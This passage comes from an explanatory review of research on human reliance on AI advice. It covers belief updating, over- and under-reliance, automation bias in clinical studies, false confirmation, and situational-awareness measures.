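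*Weighted inertial updating* avoids that problem. It assumes that people take "more likely over 21" to rule out any belief below 50 per cent. Someone at 60 per cent therefore has no reason to change, while someone at 5 per cent moves part of the way to 50. A more flexible version replaces 50 per cent with a threshold estimated from the data, since some people may take "more likely" to mean 60 or 70 per cent.

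Putting the fitted values into each model gives approximate predictions for an "over 21" recommendation:

| | Belief after starting at 2.5% | Belief after starting at 45% | Share of predictable variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' average | 32% | 53% | |
| Bayes' rule with independent errors | 7% | 69% | |
| Quasi-Bayesian | 10% | 62% | 42% |
| Contraction rule | 27% | 57% | 91% |
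| Weighted inertial updating | 29% | 48% | 91% |
| Weighted inertial updating, flexible threshold | 29% | 54% | 95% |

Both versions of inertial updating also allow for participants leaving the slider where it was, which they did in 78.6 per cent of cases. Of the 377 participants, 32 never moved it after a recommendation. But no rule fits everyone. When the researchers compared the quasi-Bayesian model with the flexible-threshold version for each participant separately, the quasi-Bayesian model was the better fit for 38 per cent of them. The researchers treat the models as descriptions of the pattern, so a good fit does not prove that people reason this way.

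Some of the large movements after a contradiction may have been sensible corrections to overconfident first judgements. Participants typically took about four seconds over those first judgements, and only 62 per cent of them were right. Someone who drags a slider to 2 per cent that quickly may not really be 98 per cent sure.

The comparison with Bayes' rule also depends on treating the AI's errors as independent of what the participant saw. If an AI classifies an obviously young face as over 21, it may have detected something unusual, and its disagreement could be stronger evidence than its average record implies. Kovach and colleagues acknowledge that, without this assumption, almost any change between two intermediate beliefs could fit Bayes' rule. Starting beliefs of exactly 0 or 100 per cent provide a firmer test, because under Bayes' rule no evidence should change them. The researchers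 report that their participants' behaviour conflicts with this prediction too, although a person who set the slider to 0 may have meant only "very unlikely".

Agreement had almost no effect on extreme beliefs in the photograph experiment, but it sharply raised confidence in the self-diagnosis and drone experiments. A lack of room to rise can't fully explain this, because the photograph participants, on average, stopped responding to an "over 21" recommendation once their own estimate passed about 62 per cent. The form of the question may explain the difference. The self-diagnosis and drone participants had to rate their confidence again after the advice, whereas the photograph participants could leave the slider alone and were reminded that they didn't have to change it. The photograph participants could also win money for accurate probabilities, so they may have been less inclined to report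 feeling reassured.

### Confident people switch less but can move further

Another experiment appears to contradict the finding that extreme beliefs move most. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 master's students to pick the missing panel of a visual pattern from eight options. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. They knew that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. In 206 cases where the two answers conflicted, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time when they had the lowest confidence in their own and 35.9 per cent of the time when they had the highest.

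The researchers reported an *odds ratio* of 0.58, meaning each additional point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Odds of 2 to 1 (a 67 per cent chance) at one level of confidence would fall to 1.16 to 1 (54 per cent) one point higher.

The most confident people therefore moved least in the puzzle experiment and most in the photograph experiment. These results are compatible because the probability of switching answers is different from the size of a change in belief. A participant who goes from 97.6 to 77.6 per cent sure that someone is over 21 has changed their belief by 20 points but would still answer "over 21". Another who goes from 55 to 47 per cent has changed by only 8 points but would now answer "under 21". Only the second, smaller change would count towards an adoption rate.

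This explanation relies on averages, and the average could also have fallen from 97.6 to 77.6 per cent if about a fifth of people abandoned their answer completely while the rest ignored the AI. Even then, most people who had been nearly certain would have kept their answer, which is consistent with the puzzle result.

The puzzle result comes from a small sample and an analysis the researchers ran after seeing the data. But in the drone experiments, which had 558 participants in total, those who kept their first answers had also been more confident from the start. Confident people are not necessarily right to resist the AI, however. The students' average confidence was 3.66 out of 5 when only 37 per cent of their first answers were correct. After they saw the AI's answers, their accuracy rose to 50 per cent and their confidence hardly changed. An explanation of the AI's answer then raised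 their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People may also respond to advice differently because it comes from a machine. Researchers have argued for about a decade over whether this makes people more or less willing to follow it. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) traces *algorithm aversion* to 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans. *Algorithm appreciation* comes from 2019 work by Logg and colleagues. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines it as a greater willingness to follow the same advice from an algorithm than from a person.

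The same person could show both tendencies, preferring an algorithm's advice at first and abandoning it after one visible error. The drone participants never learned of any errors, so aversion of the kind Dietvorst and colleagues described had little chance to develop. Other differences between studies matter too. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* notes that aversion is often stronger among experts, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems they had been told, or had seen, were more accurate.

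People who reject an AI's advice may not be averse to algorithms. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's evidence too little weight, but they might have treated a colleague's opinion the same way. To test for aversion, an experiment must keep the advice the same and change only whether it is labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university.

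Whether the advice was labelled as AI or human made little difference. The public changed their answer in 12.1 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 11.1 per cent with human advice. The cadets did so in 6.5 and 6.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. These figures count any change of answer, whether or not the advice had contradicted the original one, so they are not adoption rates. In the paper's summary statistics, overall switching is about twice as high, at 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, so the similarity between the two labels is more informative than the rates. The label may still have a small effect, since differences between the versions of the advice were significant in the full public sample of 9,000.

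Information about the adviser's reliability affected the cadets more than the label did. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and knowledge of AI made them better judges of when to rely on advice. But the cadets also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, who were practically guessing. People who are guessing have more to gain from almost any advice, so they should switch more often, whatever their education.

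Other changes in presentation had similarly small effects. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues delivered the same recommendations in a warm, human-like voice or a flat, mechanical one, and found no significant difference in switching or confidence. They also cite an experiment in which people who took any notice of advice used it to a similar degree whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from human peers. In the second drone experiment, participants reversed their decision in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of those with a box-like machine that displayed its verdict as text.

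All of these tasks concerned facts, and people may object more to a machine's advice when the conflict is over values. *Robots in the moral loop* compares robot and human advisers on ethical decisions in a military setting. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some participants were reluctant to credit the robot even when its advice matched their own thinking. Those who went along with its advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. Remarks like these are evidence about trust in the robot rather than reliance on it.

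## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An adoption rate shows how often people switch to the AI's answer, but two separate rates are needed to show whether they switch in the right conflicts. The *over-reliance rate* is how often people adopt the AI's answer in conflicts where their own was right. The *under-reliance rate* is how often they keep their own answer in conflicts where the AI was right.

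In the 1,000-case example, the person was right in 105 conflicts and the AI in 255. Suppose the person adopts the AI's answer in 53 of the 105 and 215 of the 255, and so rejects it in 40 of the 255. Their over-reliance rate is about 50 per cent and their under-reliance rate about 16 per cent. Neither can be worked out from the overall adoption rate of 74 per cent. When a question has three or more possible answers, a person can also swap one wrong answer for another, which counts towards neither rate.

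Published figures often use a different denominator, such as all consultations. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. In about 7 per cent of consultations, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. They note that earlier studies in other medical fields found between 6 and 11 per cent. Figures this low can occur even when people often follow wrong advice. In the example, someone who follows half the wrong advice that contradicts a right answer makes 53 mistakes, which is only 5 per cent of all 1,000 cases. The 7 per cent may also include cases where the expert would have changed the estimate on a second look anyway.

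### Discrimination and willingness

A person can make fewer over-reliance errors by getting better at spotting bad advice or by following less advice overall. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell a signal from noise, measures these separately.

In each conflict, the person forms an impression of how good the advice is, perhaps from the AI's explanation or from their own doubts. The theory assumes that these impressions follow a bell curve, with a higher average when the advice is right, and that the person adopts the advice whenever the impression passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe their behaviour:

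*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]*

H is the share of right advice the person adopts, and F is the share of wrong advice they adopt. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. *Discrimination*, d′, is the ability to tell good advice from bad. The *criterion*, c, is negative for someone inclined to adopt advice and positive for someone inclined to reject it. The person in the example has a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.5.

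If a manager then warns this person that the AI makes mistakes, without explaining how to recognise them, the person becomes more reluctant to follow the AI's advice but no better at judging it.

| | Right advice adopted (of 255) | Wrong advice adopted (of 105) | d′ | c | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 215 | 53 | 1 | −0.5 | 862 |
| After the warning | 128 | 17 | 1 | 0.5 | 811 |
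| Better discrimination instead of a warning | 215 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 898 |

The warning prevents 36 errors of following wrong advice but causes 87 errors of rejecting right advice. It is worthwhile only if the first kind of error is at least 2.4 times as harmful as the second. The warning would look like a clear success in a study that tested people only with wrong advice.

The same warning would be useful with a poor AI. When radiologists disagreed with the fracture software about children with brittle bone disease, they were right 76 of 86 times. Someone with the adoption rates in the first row of the table would make about 40 errors in those 86 disagreements, but about 17 after the warning.

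Calculating discrimination requires a record of what the person thought before receiving the advice. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, had 295 people judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance that was right half the time and was said to come from either an AI or other people. The researchers used d′ to measure how well participants told real faces from generated ones, which is a different skill from telling good guidance from bad.

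Participants' averages imply that they agreed with roughly 30 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17 of the 40 incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.9 for judging the guidance. But people in an earlier experiment had classified these faces with about 72 per cent accuracy. Someone that accurate who ignored the guidance would agree with about 29 correct pieces and 11 incorrect ones, for a d′ of 1.2. Participants saw the face and the guidance together, so their d′ for judging the guidance also reflects their skill at judging faces.

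The comparison also suggests that the guidance did more harm than good, since it added about six agreements when it was wrong and only one or two when it was right. Some of this difference may be an artefact of how Pearson and colleagues chose the faces. They picked ones that earlier participants had classified fairly well, and part of that success would have been luck that a new group could not repeat.

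### Automation bias and reasonable deference

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) describes the two kinds of error it produces. In an *error of commission*, the person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an *error of omission*, the person fails to act because the AI did not prompt them. A radiographer commits the first kind by reporting a fracture because the software marked a harmless shadow, and the second by overlooking a fracture because the software marked nothing. An error of omission may involve no conflict, since the radiographer may never have formed her own view.

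Over-reliance is an outcome, while automation bias is a way of reaching decisions, and either can occur without the other. In the 1,000-case example, a person who is 70 per cent sure of every answer does best to side with the AI in every conflict. Their over-reliance rate is 100 per cent, even though they have weighed the evidence correctly. Someone who copies the AI without looking at the X-rays shows automation bias even in the 850 cases where the AI is right.

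To tell bias from reasonable deference, researchers need evidence of what people examined before deciding. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study that offers such evidence. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time when they had the AI prompts.

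This study offers stronger evidence of automation bias than most, because the readers' search changed as well as their answers. But it had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Spending less time on unmarked areas is also sensible if the AI rarely misses anything, so whether the readers were biased depends partly on how often they had reason to expect a miss.

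Rosbach and colleagues infer bias from weaker evidence. The AI's estimate influenced the pathologists' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. The researchers attribute this to *anchoring*, in which one piece of information disproportionately influences a judgement. But the AI improved the pathologists' performance overall, and a Bayesian would also give an accurate adviser considerable weight. The AI's influence was excessive only if it was more than its accuracy justified.

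The pathologists relied on the AI more when they worked against a timer. Wrong advice did not overturn correct judgements more often under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Relying more on the AI was at least partly reasonable, because time pressure made the pathologists less accurate on their own but did not affect the AI.

### Radiologists and physicians given wrong advice

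The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
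|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience helped only when the suggestions were wrong. With wrong suggestions, even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that put a mammogram in too high a category.

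The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the fall in the inexperienced group's accuracy, from 79.7 per cent with right suggestions to 19.8 per cent with wrong ones, is not an over-reliance rate. If that group would have been right half the time unaided, right suggestions raised its accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If it would have been right 75 per cent of the time, right suggestions raised its accuracy by about 5 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 55.

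Less deference would not necessarily have helped the inexperienced radiologists. They followed most of the wrong suggestions, but they also departed from a fifth of the right ones. Someone who copied every suggestion in the 40-mammogram test would have scored 70 per cent. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62 per cent and the very experienced ones about 71. In signal detection terms, the inexperienced radiologists were poor at telling good suggestions from bad, and a warning to be more sceptical would not have fixed that.

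*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Right advice greatly improved their accuracy, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision-support systems raised the risk of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26 per cent. If clinicians were wrong in 30 per cent of cases on their own, they would be wrong in about 38 per cent with a faulty system. This effect is much smaller than the one in the mammography experiment, partly because the meta-analysis compares wrong advice with no advice instead of with right advice.

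People over-rely on wrong advice from humans as well as from machines. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Two of the eight pieces of advice were wrong. Both the radiologists and the other physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and its stated source made no significant difference to their accuracy.

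The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, yet they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. This shows the gap between trust and reliance more clearly than the radiographers' self-reports do, because Gaube and colleagues measured reliance through the radiologists' diagnoses.

Gaube and colleagues also looked at how individual doctors differed. With wrong advice, 28 per cent of the radiologists got both diagnoses wrong and 28 per cent got both right. Among the other physicians, 42 per cent got both wrong and 17 per cent got both right. The researchers call doctors who got both wrong susceptible and those who got both right critical. But each doctor received only two pieces of wrong advice, so chance alone would produce similar figures. If every radiologist had an even chance of making the right diagnosis each time, a quarter would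 get both wrong and a quarter both right. The figures are therefore better evidence of the average error rate, about 50 per cent for radiologists and 62 per cent for the others, than of stable differences between susceptible and critical doctors.

### Students, trainees and users of language models

In their radiography experiment, Rainey and colleagues recorded participants' diagnoses before and after the advice. Participants saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the software, followed by its diagnosis. The researchers did not plant any errors, but the software, which had done well in laboratory tests, was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

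| | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% | +13.0 |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% | +14.7 |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

Both the students and the radiographers ended up more accurate overall, even though the software was wrong almost half the time. One reason is that they had started out less accurate on the examinations the software got right, so they had more room to improve where its advice was good. The students reported changing their minds more often than the radiographers did, but they gained slightly less from right advice and lost more to wrong advice. They seem to have been more willing to change their minds without being better at telling right advice from wrong.

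The differences between students and radiographers are uncertain. Only 53 final decisions by students and 39 by radiographers followed wrong advice, and neither group was significantly more accurate than the other in any condition. Each change is also a net figure, so a fall of 9.6 points could mean that about one student in ten switched from a right answer to a wrong one, or that more did while others corrected a wrong answer. Many participants viewed the images on their phones, which may have made them less sure of what they saw.

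*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect of training, but on very little evidence. In the study, 21 clinicians and trainees each reviewed four children's records, two of them with software that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was right, trainees were correct 69 per cent of the time and fully trained clinicians 56 per cent. When it was wrong, trainees were never correct, while fully trained clinicians were correct 67 per cent of the time.

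Those last two figures come from four and six decisions. Four of the ten were correct, all by trained clinicians. If the correct answers had fallen at random among the ten, the trainees would have got none of them about 7 per cent of the time. The wrong suggestions also concerned only two children, and one child's notes still contained a sentence that gave away the diagnosis, which the researchers had failed to remove. The result fits the pattern in mammography and radiography, where wrong advice harmed the performance of less experienced people more, but it adds little evidence for that pattern.

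Training in the use of AI may not prevent over-reliance either. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions, while for the other group the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three cases. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specified that graders would not know which group a physician belonged to.

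The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately. Because they were free to ignore the model, the result is more relevant to ordinary work than results from experiments that showed everyone the advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty suggestions were worse than none. As Sánchez points out, it also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, only that it did not make these physicians immune to errors.

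Under-reliance has received less attention in clinical studies, but it may explain a well-known disappointing result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. Physicians may have rejected good suggestions because they contradicted a first impression, or they may have asked the model unhelpful questions and never received good suggestions. Only the first would be under-reliance, and Sánchez notes that the trial did not test which explanation was correct.

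### False confirmation

In 45 of the 1,000 cases, the person and the AI make the same mistake, so there is no conflict to resolve. These cases make up a third of the person's 138 remaining errors before the warning, and 44 per cent of the 102 that remain with better discrimination. As people get better at resolving conflicts, false agreement accounts for a larger share of their errors.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for false confirmation in the same experiment on tumour cells. Numerical estimates can agree to different degrees, so they examined how closely the AI's estimate matched a pathologist's mistaken first estimate. The closer the match, the more the pathologist's final estimate was in line with the AI's. The pathologists also weighted advice differently depending on whether it agreed with them, and their confidence generally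 rose when it did.

A final estimate close to the AI's is, by itself, weak evidence that the AI influenced it. A pathologist who starts at 40 per cent and receives advice of 42 per cent will finish close to the AI even if she ignores it. The rise in confidence is stronger evidence, because starting close to the AI's estimate would not in itself make her more confident.

Time pressure made pathologists rely more on the AI overall, but it weakened the link between advice that matched their own view and their final answer. The researchers had expected a stronger link, since people in a hurry often fall back on what they already believe. One possible explanation is that pathologists with less time attended less to whether the AI agreed with them and relied on it more in every case.

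Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the physicians revised it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. The physicians had already made these mistakes before they saw the AI's advice, so this share does not show that the AI caused them.

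False confirmation does harm by preventing corrections that people would otherwise have made. Suppose that, without an AI, a doctor would have reconsidered 15 of her 45 mistakes and corrected 10 of them. If the AI's agreement reassures her so that she reconsiders only 3 and corrects 2, her patients receive 8 fewer correct diagnoses. Measuring this harm requires a comparison group that gets no advice but has the same opportunity to reconsider.

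False confirmation is also hard to detect at work. A hospital that reviews only the cases where its doctors and software disagree will miss all 45. To find them, it would have to check a sample of the agreements against later tests or an independent opinion.

### Planted errors and rare errors

One obvious objection to these experiments is that the advice was wrong far too often. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 per cent of the test suggestions wrong, Gaube and colleagues made 25 per cent wrong, and Qazi and colleagues gave one group suggestions that were wrong half the time. Sánchez notes that the error rate in the mammography experiment is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible but not how large the effect would be in routine screening.

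A more accurate AI gives people fewer mistakes to follow, but each mistake may be harder to catch, because someone who has learned that the AI is nearly always right has good reason to side with it. Both effects can be calculated using signal detection. The calculation assumes that the person is still right in 70 per cent of 1,000 cases, that their errors are independent of the AI's, that their discrimination stays at a d′ of 1, and that they set their threshold to minimise errors.

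| AI accuracy | Conflicts in which the person is right | Over-reliance rate | Over-reliance errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 210 | 31% | 65 |
| 85% | 105 | 65% | 68 |
| 98% | 14 | 99% | 14 |

With the most accurate AI, the person gives up far fewer right answers because of bad advice, but catches almost none of the AI's mistakes. Deferring to the AI is reasonable because, at 98 per cent accuracy, it is right in 294 of the 308 conflicts, and a vague feeling that its advice is wrong is not enough reason to reject it. If the person also stops examining each case closely, they will become worse at telling right advice from wrong and may miss even clear mistakes.

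None of the clinical experiments described here compared common errors with rare ones, so the idea that people catch a smaller share of rare errors remains a prediction. Frequent errors may also make participants suspicious. Trust fell during Rainey and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that people may follow wrong advice more readily when a system rarely gives them reason to doubt it. Other features of the experiments could have made participants more likely to follow wrong advice than they would be in practice. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the first ten suggestions radiologists saw were correct, and a wrong rating could not harm a patient.

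Evidence from patient care is scarce. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent of cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Clinicians caught most of the computer's mistakes, whereas in the mammography experiment even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion.

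The difference may depend on how easily a person can check the advice. A doctor can look at the tracing and see whether the heartbeat is irregular. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice was particularly harmful on two X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Doctors often miss disease in these places even without an AI.

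## Situational awareness when the machine disagrees

To check an AI's advice, a person needs to know something about the case beyond what the AI has told them. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides this knowledge, called situational awareness, into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025, *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*).

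Suppose an air-defence operator on a warship sees an unidentified track, a radar contact that nobody has matched to an aircraft. It is 60 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres per second, and has not answered the ship's request to identify itself. At the level of perception, the operator notices these facts and that the track is climbing. At the level of comprehension, she realises that it is following an airline route out of a civilian airport, so it is probably an airliner with a faulty transponder (the device that should have answered). At the level of projection, she expects that an airliner would turn north within a minute, while an attacker would keep approaching and in two minutes be 30 kilometres away, close enough to fire.

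Her awareness can fail at any level. She might misread the climb as a descent, see the climb without knowing about the airline route, or recognise an airliner without expecting it to turn.

If an AI system labels the track hostile and the operator rejects the label, she may have noticed the climb, or she may distrust the system because it has raised false alarms all week. Scoring only her decision would not distinguish these cases. But if the track then levelled off and began to descend towards the ship, an operator who had been watching its height would be more likely to change her mind in time.

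### Testing awareness and asking people to rate it

The best-known test of situational awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter pauses the task without warning, blanks the screen and asks questions with known answers. The operator might have to say how high an aircraft is, what kind it probably is and where it will be in a minute.

*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) shows how the scoring works. Participants supervised two unmanned ground vehicles and, at each of five pauses, answered one question per vehicle at each of the three levels, for a maximum of 30 points. The total can hide where awareness failed. Someone with 20 points could have answered every perception and comprehension question correctly and every projection question incorrectly.

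The main alternative is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, in which people rate their own awareness after the task. They answer ten questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and the experimenter combines the answers:

*SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)*

*Demand* covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation seemed. *Supply* covers the person's available attention, including their alertness and concentration. *Understanding* covers how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation felt.

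Suppose the operator's ratings total 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 20 for supply, which gives a score of 23. If the AI's disagreement makes the situation feel more complicated and demand rises to 16, her score falls to 19, even if she knows as much about the track as before.

A more basic weakness of self-ratings is that people cannot account for what they don't know they have missed. An operator who wrongly believes that the track is descending may give her understanding the highest rating. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a direct comparison of the two methods. SAGAT measured what people accurately knew, while SART was more closely related to their confidence and to how well they thought they had done. False confirmation could therefore raise people's SART scores by making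 them more confident, even if they learned nothing about the case.

Self-ratings still have some value. Wattearachchi and colleagues used both methods with 31 people guiding a simulated robot swarm, and SAGAT scores correlated with both SART scores and performance. SART also works where pausing is impractical. Wang and colleagues used it for short simulations in which 18 people monitored autonomous vehicles for hazards. Participants rated their awareness lower when monitoring drones than ground vehicles, because the drones seemed more demanding and harder to understand. Without a test, the researchers could not establish how much less the participants actually knew.

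SAGAT's pauses interrupt the task, and people may start watching for whatever the last set of questions covered. Greater awareness also does not guarantee better decisions. Wattearachchi and colleagues cite a study in which a new fighter aircraft improved pilots' SAGAT scores but not their mission performance, partly because they had not adapted their tactics to what they now knew.

### Awareness of the world, the machine and each other

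The SAGAT questions about the track measure awareness of the world. The operator also needs to know what the machine is doing, which information it uses and when it is likely to fail. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) measures awareness of the world and of the machine separately. Participants played a game with an AI agent and answered 48 SAGAT questions about things such as each player's location and remaining health. They also took a separate three-question quiz on what the agent would do in particular situations.

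An operator's awareness of how the machine works affects how much weight she should give its disagreement. Suppose she knows that the system labels as hostile every aircraft that fails to identify itself. From the label she learns only that the aircraft has not identified itself, which she already knew, so she has no new reason to change her mind. Someone who knows as much about the aircraft but doesn't know this rule might count its silence twice, once directly and again through the label.

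*Shared awareness* exists when the operator and the machine have the same correct picture of the information that both need. It differs from agreement, since the two can agree on a wrong answer. They can also disagree when they have the same information, for instance because they use different thresholds for treating an aircraft as a threat.

### Returning to the evidence or choosing between answers

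A contradiction could improve awareness by prompting people to recheck the evidence. When the AI labels the track hostile, the operator might check its height again, look up the airline timetable and notice something she had missed.

But a contradiction could also keep the operator from searching for evidence. She now has two candidate answers, "airliner" and "hostile", and may ask only whether she trusts herself or the machine more. If the AI's answer takes the place of her own investigation, this is a form of automation bias, even if she ends up rejecting that answer.

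| Measure | If people return to the evidence | If people only choose between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | More looks at the original evidence | More looks at the AI's answer but not at the evidence |
| Information requests | More checks of the facts | Few checks, or a request for somebody else to decide |
| Decision time | Longer | Longer if the choice is difficult |
| Awareness test | Higher scores | No improvement, or lower scores |

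The best evidence on gaze comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), in which 38 doctors treated simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors could examine a mannequin, a paper chart and a monitor showing vital signs. They chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation, and chose again. The researchers had written all of the recommendations. Each doctor received four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

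Eye-tracking worked for 19 of the doctors. After an unsafe recommendation, they looked at the AI's screen more often than after a safe one, averaging 960 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 700. They did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient.

The additional attention went mainly to the recommendation itself. The screen also displayed four kinds of explanation, such as which measurements had most influenced the AI. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the same 19 doctors and found an average of 94 fixations on these explanations after unsafe advice and 75 after safe advice. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.2 out of 4 overall, but their ratings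 for each type were unrelated to how often they had looked at it.

These gaze patterns fit the idea that people choose between two answers. The doctors wanted a second opinion from a senior colleague in 40 per cent of cases before seeing any advice, and in 57 per cent after unsafe advice. These requests are harder to interpret, because a colleague might direct a doctor back to the evidence or might just settle the disagreement.

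The doctors did well without looking much more at the evidence. They said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations from being given automatically, compared with 29 per cent of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92 per cent if requests for a second opinion are included. A doctor may recognise an extreme dose from the number alone, particularly if they have just examined the patient and remember the chart. Subtler mistakes might require another look at the evidence.

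Safe advice could contradict the doctors too, as the 29 per cent shows, so the experiment mostly compares large conflicts with smaller ones. If every conflict sent doctors back to the chart to the same extent, comparing safe with unsafe advice would not reveal it. Festor and colleagues also did not test what the doctors knew about the patients after seeing the advice.

Advice can lead people to gather less information even when it improves their decisions. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had to pick out a hostile ship and could take steps to gather information before deciding. They took about a fifth fewer steps with an automated aid (an average of 15.85, compared with 20.01 without it), yet they were more accurate. Participants who took more steps tended to be more accurate. The study compared having an aid with not having one, so it does not show what happened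 when the aid disagreed with a participant.

### Why a longer decision is weak evidence

Participants in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' self-diagnosis experiment took longer to make their final choice when the AI contradicted them. They may have spent the extra time thinking about the symptoms, but they may also have spent it reading an unexpected recommendation or hesitating between two answers.

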